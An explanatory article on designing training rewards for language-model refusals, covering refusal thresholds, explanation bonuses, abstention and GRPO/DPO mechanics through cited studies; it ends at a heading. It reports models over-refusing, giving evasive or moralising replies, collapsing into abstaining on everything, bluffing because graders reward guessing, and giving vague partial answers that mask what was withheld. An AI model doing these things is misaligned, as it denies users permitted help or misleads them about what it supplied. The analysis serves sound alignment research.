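# Designing training rewards that balance correct refusals, explanations, useful alternatives and over-refusal

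## What a good refusal is, and how preference training works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. After this training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further to help with most requests and refuse some. They define which requests or outputs count as unsafe in a set of written rules called a content policy.

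A model that should refuse some requests can fail in two ways. Unsafe compliance means answering a request, or part of one, that the policy says the model should not answer. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. A model could avoid the first failure by refusing everything, or the second by answering everything. It is difficult to find a training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase, under which neither strategy scores well.

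### The range of responses

If a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, nothing in the request is alarming apart from the word "kill", and the model should simply answer. If another user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model should not give working instructions. A harder case is a user who asks what current, battery and wire length will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, because people who stage firework displays need those figures and somebody building a bomb might need them too.

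*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, uses a pyrotechnics question to illustrate dual-use requests, where the information has both legitimate and harmful uses and the wording does not settle which the user intends. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the same information in two ways. o3 gave a complete answer with a list of components to the dry, technical version, but a one-line refusal to the version that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

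A model has more to choose from than those two replies:

| Response | What the user with the pyrotechnics question receives |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The current, battery, wire and resistance, with the calculation |
| Partial compliance | A general account of how firing circuits work, without the figures that someone could act on harmfully |
| Refusal with reason and alternative | A statement that the model will not give the figures, the reason, and something usable, such as a list of specifications to request from the manufacturer |
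| Hard refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |

A real reply can fit more than one of these rows. OpenAI's later model GPT-5 declined to give the figures and explained why, then pointed to fire-safety standards and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. Researchers also disagree about what partial compliance involves. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply with no explicit refusal, which creates an illusion of compliance. GPT-5's reply, by contrast, opened with what it was leaving out. The difference matters because the firework technician has to know the figures are missing to look for them elsewhere.

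### Four aims

Training for good refusals has four aims:

1. The model refuses the requests that the content policy rules out.
2. When it refuses, it explains why.
3. It offers a safe alternative that serves the user's legitimate goal, which is the part of a refusal known as redirection.
4. It does not refuse harmless requests.

Weak explanations and redirections can be easy to mistake for good ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes the formulaic refusal statement from the rationale, and rationales that name the requested action from generic ones that mention only "such a request". A generic rationale gives a reason but tells the user very little. Similarly, a redirection may offer help with something else without providing any.

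Current models partly meet these two aims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used a language model to help sort the replies. The models declined in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical objection as the reason and 23% gave no reason. The models offered other help in 55% of refusals and supplied some substantive alternative in the same reply in 39%, though the study did not grade how useful the alternatives were. Bare refusals were concentrated in three older models and made up 92% of the refusals from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Because the researchers kept only prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, these figures don't cover refusals of harmless requests.

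In December 2025, the data company micro1 published *Safety Without Over-Refusal* (Fitoussy and Zhang, 2025), a proposal that lists all four aims as a single training objective. It gives no formula for the objective or weights for its parts, and it reports no training experiment. Its only experiment is a red-team test, a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output, on five existing models. Reviewers judged 30.7% of the 740 responses harmful. This result is a reason to want better training, but it isn't evidence that the proposed objective would provide it.

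A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, because it cannot answer reliably. For instance, the question may concern a document the user never supplied. This kind of refusal is called abstention. Abstention is right when the answer would probably have been wrong, whereas a safety refusal can be right because the answer would have been accurate. Researchers can measure abstention by writing questions they know are unanswerable and counting how often a model abstains, but whether a request is too dangerous depends on a policy and on how someone interprets it. Experiments on abstention are therefore often cleaner, but their results may not apply to safety refusals.

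### Preference training, step by step

Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good responses, which produces the starting model, or reference model. Preference training then works from comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model marks the better one, creating a preference pair. Labellers may also rank a longer list, typically of four to nine responses (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), and the developers break each ranking down into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

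The next step turns the pairs into scores. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a prompt *x* and a response *y*. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to choices. It assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

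Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r* of the preferred response − *r* of the other).

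Since only the difference between scores matters, adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. The scale therefore has no built-in point at which a response becomes acceptable. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, one is still preferred, and training still raises its score.

The developers now train the chatbot itself to produce responses that score highly, but they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

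$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much the probabilities that the two models assign to responses differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot may end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

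The strength of the penalty varies widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set its weight at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than a tenth of a point off the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

PPO, long the standard algorithm for this stage, samples responses from the chatbot, scores them, and compares each score with the one that a second network, the value model, predicted for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. PPO makes the words of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also clips each update to keep any single batch of responses from changing the model too much. PPO needs a lot of memory because the chatbot, the starting model, the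 reward model and the value model all have to be loaded at once.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, removes the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the expectation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each advantage as the response's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four responses to the question about the frozen process refuse and score 0 while the fourth helps and scores 1, the helpful response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. If all four refuse and score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt, even if the refusals were wrong.

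DPO skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form: the starting model's probabilities, multiplied by an amount that grows with the reward. Turned round, that relation expresses the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that contains no separate reward model:

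$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred response, *y_w*, more likely and the rejected response, *y_l*, less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs. If none of them shows a helpful answer preferred over a needless refusal, the model isn't directly trained to prefer the helpful answer.

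### Why a single score goes wrong

A labeller comparing two replies to a delicate question may weigh safety, usefulness, clarity and tone, but records only one choice. The reward model trained on these choices combines these aims into one score. A dull but safe refusal can get the same score as a useful but slightly risky answer, and a developer who sees the score rise cannot tell which aim is improving. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily.

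In the classic case, Anthropic's 2022 work, crowdworkers built two sets of comparisons. In the helpfulness set, they chose the better response. In the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers labeled as the worse one. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on helpfulness had in effect learned to prefer the more harmful response. Training on both sets worked far better, especially for large models. Weighting the harmlessness data ten times as heavily reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest.

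A reward model that handled both sets well did not guarantee a good chatbot. In earlier runs, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a harmful request, and the model only has to recognise the request as harmful to use it, which is easier to learn than giving real help. The data added to the problem because the crowdworkers kept picking the more harmful reply, so the later turns of their conversations contained no examples of a thoughtful refusal. This is the developers' interpretation of their training runs rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it fits what they measured. The chatbot's harmlessness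 scores had risen to the extreme top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores had not. They partly remedied this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

The reward model also undervalued abstention. In one test, it scored an admission of ignorance about American presidential elections far below a fluent explanation that gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538.

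### Constitutional AI and what came after

Later in 2022 another Anthropic team tried to remove the cause of the evasiveness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers using one of the principles and rewrote them. For example, it replaced instructions for getting into a neighbour's wifi with a warning that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The team trained a new model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of the new model's responses and picked the less harmful one, producing 182,831 comparisons. The team combined these with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to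 train one reward model.

They reported that the resulting chatbot was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than its predecessors at a given level of helpfulness. Part of that gain may come from the team's new instructions to these crowdworkers, which were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older models had not been trained under that standard. The reward was still a single number, and too much training against it made some replies overly harsh and added stock comfort to others, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did making the comparison labels less confident.

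Both companies have since changed their approach. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was still a list of principles, which Fortune (2026) traced to sources including the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company published a new one that relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank responses. Anthropic also describes separate, more detailed guidelines for areas such as medical advice and cybersecurity.

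OpenAI changed how the reward is calculated. Its rule-based rewards start with a helpfulness score and add points for particular features of a response. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the comply-or-refuse training used for o3 with safe-completion training, which scores safety and helpfulness separately and multiplies the two scores.

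## The cost of refusing wrongly and of answering wrongly

A chatbot often has to reply to a dual-use request, such as the pyrotechnics question, without knowing what the user intends. The rewards a developer sets for good and bad replies therefore determine how suspicious a request must be before refusing has a higher expected reward than answering.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose that a request is either harmless or harmful, and that the model can only answer or refuse. Each of the four outcomes needs a reward:

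| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | +B | −H |
| Model refuses | −O | +R |

B and R are the rewards for the two right decisions, O is the penalty for over-refusal and H is the penalty for unsafe compliance. If *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, the average rewards are:

$$\text{answering: } (1-p)B - pH \qquad\qquad \text{refusing: } pR - (1-p)O$$

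Refusing earns more when *p*(R + H) is greater than (1 − *p*)(B + O), which rearranges to:

$$p > \frac{B+O}{B+O+R+H}$$

If B, O and R are all 1 and H is 5, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25, so the model should refuse when a request has more than a one in four chance of being harmful. Just above that threshold, nearly three out of four refusals turn away someone with a harmless request. The developer has accepted this by penalizing an unsafe answer five times as heavily as a needless refusal.

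Only two sums affect the decision: B + O, which the model loses by refusing a harmless request instead of answering it, and R + H, which it loses by answering a harmful request instead of refusing it. A reward of 2 for answering a harmless request and 0 for refusing it therefore gives the same threshold as +1 and −1. To reduce over-refusal, a developer can raise either the reward for answering harmless requests or the penalty for refusing them, and equal increases have the same effect on the threshold.

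No single value of the penalty H suits every request. If H is 1, which might be about right for a request for a neighbour's wifi password, the threshold is 0.5. If H is 50, the threshold falls to about 0.04. Using one penalty for everything will make the model refuse too often when the possible harm is minor or too rarely when it is serious.

The model can also comply partially. Suppose that this earns 0.5 on a harmless request, because the user gets some of what they wanted, and −1 on a harmful one. With the other rewards unchanged, a full answer is best when the probability of harm is below 0.11, a partial answer between 0.11 and 0.43, and a refusal above 0.43. These values are invented, but they show why a model with a middle option can refuse less often without fully answering requests that are more likely to be harmful.

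Training pushes the model towards whatever earned more reward on similar prompts, and the model doesn't work through this sum before it replies. Its behaviour therefore also depends on how well it can tell the two kinds of request apart and on how many of each the training set contains.

### How a bonus for good refusals causes over-refusal

Now suppose the developer wants refusals to come with a reason and adds 1 point for a well-explained one. The effect depends on which refusals qualify:

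| Bonus | Refusing a harmful request | Refusing a harmless request | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 point for any well-explained refusal | +2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 point only if refusing was right | +2 | −1 | 0.22 |

If a request has a 20% chance of being harmful, answering it earns −0.2 on average and refusing it earns −0.6, so the model should answer. If every well-explained refusal gets a bonus, refusing earns 0.4 and becomes the better choice, even though four out of five people who send such a request mean no harm. If only correct refusals get the bonus, refusing earns −0.4 and the model should still answer.

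An unrestricted bonus for explanations is an easy mistake to make. A grader that judges only the quality of the explanation will give full marks to a polite, well-explained refusal to help with a frozen process on a laptop. The formula subtracts this bonus from B + O and leaves the denominator unchanged. A 2-point bonus lowers the threshold to zero, so the model earns the most reward by politely refusing every request. A bonus for redirection has the same effect if the grader does not check whether the user needed redirecting.

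Restricting the bonus to correct refusals makes the problem smaller, but the threshold still drops because refusing a harmful request now earns more, which offsets the penalty for more wrong refusals. The developer can restore the threshold of 0.25 by raising O from 1 to about 1.33. With the unrestricted bonus, O would have to rise to about 2.33. Alternatively, the developer can leave R at 1 and split it, so that a bare refusal earns part of the point and a good explanation earns the rest.

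Raising the reward for correct answers in one kind of case can make a model less accurate in another, even if the reward can't be earned there. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small coding models to judge whether Python functions contained a bug. The verdict "correct" always earned 0.3. The verdict "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed, which is impossible for a correct function. When the larger reward was about 0.8, the models recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions, compared with 80% and 74% before training. When it was about 1.25, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

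The researchers attribute this to the model using the same weights for both kinds of function, so an update that makes "buggy" more likely on faulty functions also makes it more likely on sound ones. They ran each model once at each reward level, and they tested code rather than dangerous requests. But a chatbot also uses the same weights for harmful and harmless requests, so a very large reward for correct refusals could plausibly produce wrong ones too.

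### The confidence needed to answer

Deciding whether to abstain involves the same choice, with the probability of being wrong in place of the probability of harm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff partly because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way.

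They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *q*, the average reward for answering is:

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Conversely, a penalty of λ sets the required confidence at λ/(1 + λ), a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. This is the same as the refusal threshold with B = 1, H = λ, and O and R both set to 0.

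Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring for tests, but other researchers have used it to train models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The study used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstentions also scored −1, the model almost stopped abstaining and got 39.5% of the questions wrong.

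They also varied the reward for abstaining, which makes their experiment a direct test of a bonus on every refusal:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the formula predicts. Raising that reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward the best of the three, but their main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an abstention as zero, which is what the neutral reward trains for. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The right setting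 depends on how much users value an honest "I don't know".

### Abstain-R1

The TruthRL reward does not depend on what the model says when it abstains. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the explanation. Its unanswerable questions are clear in meaning but lack information needed to solve them. One describes a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, so a useful abstention points out that *y* is missing.

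The reward depends on whether the question can be answered:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a clarification that the verifier accepts | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with no acceptable clarification | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any attempt at an answer | 0 |

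Every response in the required format earns 1 more point. The verifier, a separate small language model, compares the clarification with a reference. The developers know which questions are unanswerable, so they can restrict the explanation reward to correct abstentions. They also divide a fixed total of 1 point, so even the best abstention never earns more than a correct answer.

One entry in the table differs from the other schemes because it scores "I don't know" below a wrong answer on an answerable question. A model that recognises a question as answerable but cannot solve it therefore scores higher by guessing. The reward trains the model to notice missing information but discourages it from admitting ignorance, which the TruthRL reward encourages.

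Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They first trained it on about 4,600 worked examples of answering and abstaining, which a larger model had written. Then they used GRPO on a mix of roughly 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable questions. They tested the result on about 2,900 questions and repeated the training with smaller penalties for wrong abstention and with parts of the method removed:

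| Version | Right answers (answerable) | Wrong abstentions (answerable) | Abstentions (unanswerable) | Abstentions with a correct clarification (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Penalty of 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of −1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No clarification reward | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
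| No worked examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The threshold formula accounts for much of this. Suppose the model would solve 60% of answerable questions and the verifier would accept 80% of its clarifications. With no penalty for wrong abstention, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.41. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 0.56, and a penalty of 1 to 0.65. Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered. A penalty of 0.5 reduced both right and wrong abstentions, as expected with a higher threshold.

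When the penalty went from −0.5 to −1, wrong abstentions fell while right ones rose, which a change of threshold alone cannot explain. Either the stronger penalty taught the model to distinguish slightly better between questions it should answer and questions it should not, or the difference of a few points is ordinary variation between training runs.

Removing the clarification reward lowered wrong abstentions from 20.4% to 17.2%, below the original model's rate. Explanation quality fell only slightly, with 78% of the remaining right abstentions including a correct clarification, compared with 81% before. Most of the model's ability to explain itself came from the worked examples, without which it hardly ever did so correctly. The clarification reward seems to have made the model somewhat more willing to abstain in general, even though it applied only to right abstentions. The difference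 is small, but it is in the direction the formula predicts for an added reward.

Abstain-R1 raised correct abstention by 58.7 points and wrong abstention by 1.6 points, which looks worthwhile. However, it still declined one in five answerable questions, and the version trained without unanswerable questions gave about ten points more correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with no such training, abstained on only 8.5% of the answerable questions, but it also missed more of the unanswerable ones, abstaining on 52.2%.

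### When the reward ranks refusal too high or the model never tries it

In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO to answer from supplied documents and to refuse if the documents lacked the evidence. Correct refusals and correct answers earned the same bonus, which grew from 3 to 7 points during training, and any wrong response received a penalty of the same size.

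Refusing correctly is much easier than answering correctly, so rewarding both equally can encourage a model to refuse too often. If the model can correctly answer only half of the answerable questions, refusing earns more on average when the chance of missing evidence exceeds one in three. After training with equal rewards, wrong refusals rose from 9.9% to 35.9%, averaged over four test sets. An extra reward for reasoning that was more relevant to the question than any single document reduced them to 28.2%. The increase was small on the dataset used for training but very large on one that required unstated reasoning steps, where wrong refusals rose from 9% to 64% without the extra reward and to 55% with it. The model had apparently learned to refuse when a question looked difficult.

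The opposite failure occurs when a model refuses too rarely for training to reinforce refusal. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same rewards as TruthRL (+1, 0 and −1) to try to train models to give up on number puzzles they could not solve. After training, Qwen3 8B refused 0.5% of the puzzles. Raising the reward for refusal to 0.5 made almost no difference, because GRPO had almost no refusals to compare with the wrong answers.

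Guan and colleagues solved this by rewriting failed attempts. They kept the reasoning, replaced the wrong answer with an admission of failure and a summary of the attempt, and added the result to the training batch with a reward of 0. The model then refused 37% of the puzzles, and the share of its failures that were wrong attempts fell from 65.5% to 7%. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 59.7% before training. The larger Qwen3 14B learned to refuse from the reward alone, though less thoroughly.

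### Whether training finds the threshold

The formula describes a model that weighs each question separately, but trained models often shift towards answering or abstaining on nearly all questions at once. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics problems, which it solved 70% of the time when it answered. For that success rate, answering and abstaining are equally good at a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% and 3% of problems in two runs. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training and should have kept answering.

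With a penalty 25% above the break-even point, the model still answered 94% of the problems. Training had improved its mathematics, and its accuracy soon passed 75%, the level above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing under that penalty. A break-even point calculated from the starting model can therefore be out of date within a few dozen training steps.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to stop answering. If answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to improve the score is to become less willing to answer anything. The same weights control this willingness for easy and hard questions, so the model stops answering both. As answers become rare, the reward provides less signal to reverse the change. The KL penalty fades at the same rate, so it does not pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average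 reward rises towards zero, so training appears to be working.

They reproduced this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to begin each response by choosing whether to answer. On 500 questions that it could answer with at least 94% accuracy, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. They had designed the training mix to lose points on average, and a run with a larger model eventually recovered after more than 6,000 steps, so the collapse does not always happen and is not always permanent.

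GRPO can also cancel the penalty the developer chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and score 0, while the eighth is wrong. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the threshold moves to 0.5 regardless of the intended penalty. The same arithmetic applies to safety. If a group of responses to one harmful prompt contains only refusals and unsafe answers, raising H from 5 to 50 doesn't change their advantages.

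*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) removed that division to train one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt stated. It also scaled down all the rewards at high targets, which keeps the penalty bounded without changing the threshold. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. An earlier method that kept the division abstained at almost the same rate at every target.

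Other evidence is weaker. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the average gain from making the reward depend on the requested threshold was 0.036 on the paper's measure of usefulness, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the reward during training. It gives a larger reward for refusing questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly, and reduces that reward when a batch contains more refusals than expected.

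Che and colleagues recommend leaving the decision whether to answer out of training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, training rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold afterwards. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A safety version would need the model to report the probability that a request is harmful. That is harder to train because developers can check the model's confidence on a mathematics problem against the correct answer, but they rarely learn what a user did with a reply.

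## Scoring the explanation and the alternative offered

Abstain-R1 could reward explanations because each unanswerable question lacked one known piece of information, and the verifier only had to look for it in the explanation. Safety refusals are harder to score. The content policy usually supplies a correct reason, but many alternatives might help the user, and each has to be safe as well as useful.

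### From qualities to scores

A team at Alibaba gives a useful example in *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper on training models to refuse constructively. A user asks where to download a cracked copy of Photoshop because the lab is down and a thesis defence is less than 48 hours away. If the policy forbids help with software piracy, the model should refuse, and a developer can turn each quality of a good refusal into a question about the reply:

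| Quality | Question for the grader | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Does the reply say why the model is refusing? | "I can't help with that." |
| True reason | Does the reason match the rule that the request breaks? | Cites the risk of viruses, when the rule concerns piracy |
| Clarity | Can the user tell what the model will and won't do? | "Requests of this type may raise concerns." |
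| Brevity | Is the reason short enough not to bury the help? | Four paragraphs on copyright law |
| No moralising | Does the reply avoid judging the user? | Tells the user to have planned ahead and not to steal |
| Relevance | Does the alternative serve the user's goal? | Offers a history of Adobe |
| Usability | Could the user act on it now? | "Consider legal options." |
| Safety | Does it leave out what the policy withholds? | Warns the user away from three named piracy sites |

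Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, and a word count is enough to measure brevity. But to check whether an explanation gives the true reason for the refusal, the grader needs either the policy or a label on each training prompt naming the rule that the prompt breaks, because otherwise it can only reward reasons that sound plausible.

Some answers should count only if others are satisfactory. Suppose the developer splits a fixed reward of 1 point for a correct refusal, giving 0.4 for refusing, up to 0.3 for the reason and up to 0.3 for the alternative. Clarity, brevity and tone can determine how much of the 0.3 a true reason earns, but a false reason should earn nothing, however well the model expresses it. The reply about viruses would then get 0.4. An alternative that names the piracy sites should also earn nothing, even if it is relevant and easy to act on, and the developer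 may want to take away the rest of the point as well.

The questions about alternatives also require the grader to guess the student's goal. The student asked for Photoshop but probably wants to finish some images before the defence. If the grader assumes the student wants Photoshop itself, the best alternative is Adobe's free trial, which the student has already ruled out. If the grader assumes the goal is to edit images, free software will do.

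### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a refusal

Developers' published policies are an obvious source for these criteria. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructed models to obey users and developers except in categories that require "refusal or extra caution". By October 2025, OpenAI had changed this phrase to "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives whatever help the policy allows, so the newer wording makes partial help an expected response to a restricted request.

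Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that declines all or part of a request should say so briefly and openly, without preaching or assuming that the user means harm. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the document includes examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, which a developer could give to a grader to show what good and bad refusals look like.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has similar guidance with a different emphasis. Claude should be open about declining but does not always have to give its reasons. It may help with part of a task or suggest a safer route to the user's goal, but Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best. Anthropic also lists unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious model.

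A reward that follows these documents would therefore give more weight to openness about the refusal than to the reason for it. It would also penalise lectures, though some evidence points the other way. In AE Studio's *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, replies that affirmed an ethical principle and rebuked the request were much better than polite refusals at preventing harmful output later in the conversation, and eliminated the unwanted behaviour in three of the four models tested. The experiment measured the models' later behaviour, not how users felt, so both findings can be right. A developer could allow a plain statement that an act is wrong and penalise only remarks about the user's character or motives.

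### What users prefer

Zheng and colleagues measured how people react to different refusals. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and each person rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in total. Before seeing a reply, participants read a neutrally worded request and a motive to imagine having. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes might be to compile a humorous coffee-table book or to use the jokes against a group.

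GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance, following five strategies: hard refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance with no statement of refusal, and full compliance.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. The researchers estimated how much each kind of refusal worsened the ratings compared with full compliance. Hard refusal worsened them most, and partial compliance lowered every positive rating by less than half as much as hard refusal did. Explanation and redirection fell in between, with explanation rated slightly better than redirection, especially on transparency.

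These results support rewarding both reasons and alternatives, but they don't show how much a very good refusal could achieve. No reply combined a reason with an alternative, and the redirections offered only general resources, which are a weak form of help. The student with the thesis defence might react very differently to a refusal that named a free image editor.

The result for partial compliance is hard to use. People may have rated these replies well partly because they didn't notice that anything was missing. A developer who rewarded the same style would train the model to do something that Anthropic calls dishonest and OpenAI's rule on openness excludes. A model could comply with both policies by giving the general information and openly saying what it left out, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that kind of reply.

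Participants in the study preferred full compliance whatever motive they had been given. Those given a malicious motive reacted more negatively to being correctly refused than those given a harmless motive did to being wrongly refused. Motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected. Participants' opinions about what was ethically appropriate also shifted towards whatever the chatbot had done.

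The reward therefore cannot be based on user preference alone. A reward model trained on these ratings would give higher scores to replies that answer malicious requests, as Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model did in 2022. It is safer to use such ratings only to compare replies that the policy already permits, so that users can influence how the model refuses but not whether it should.

The researchers also could not verify that participants stayed in character, and each participant saw single replies instead of a conversation. The 20 requests in the user study appeared harmless, so the results may not apply to requests for something plainly dangerous.

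### Reference, checklist or overall judgement

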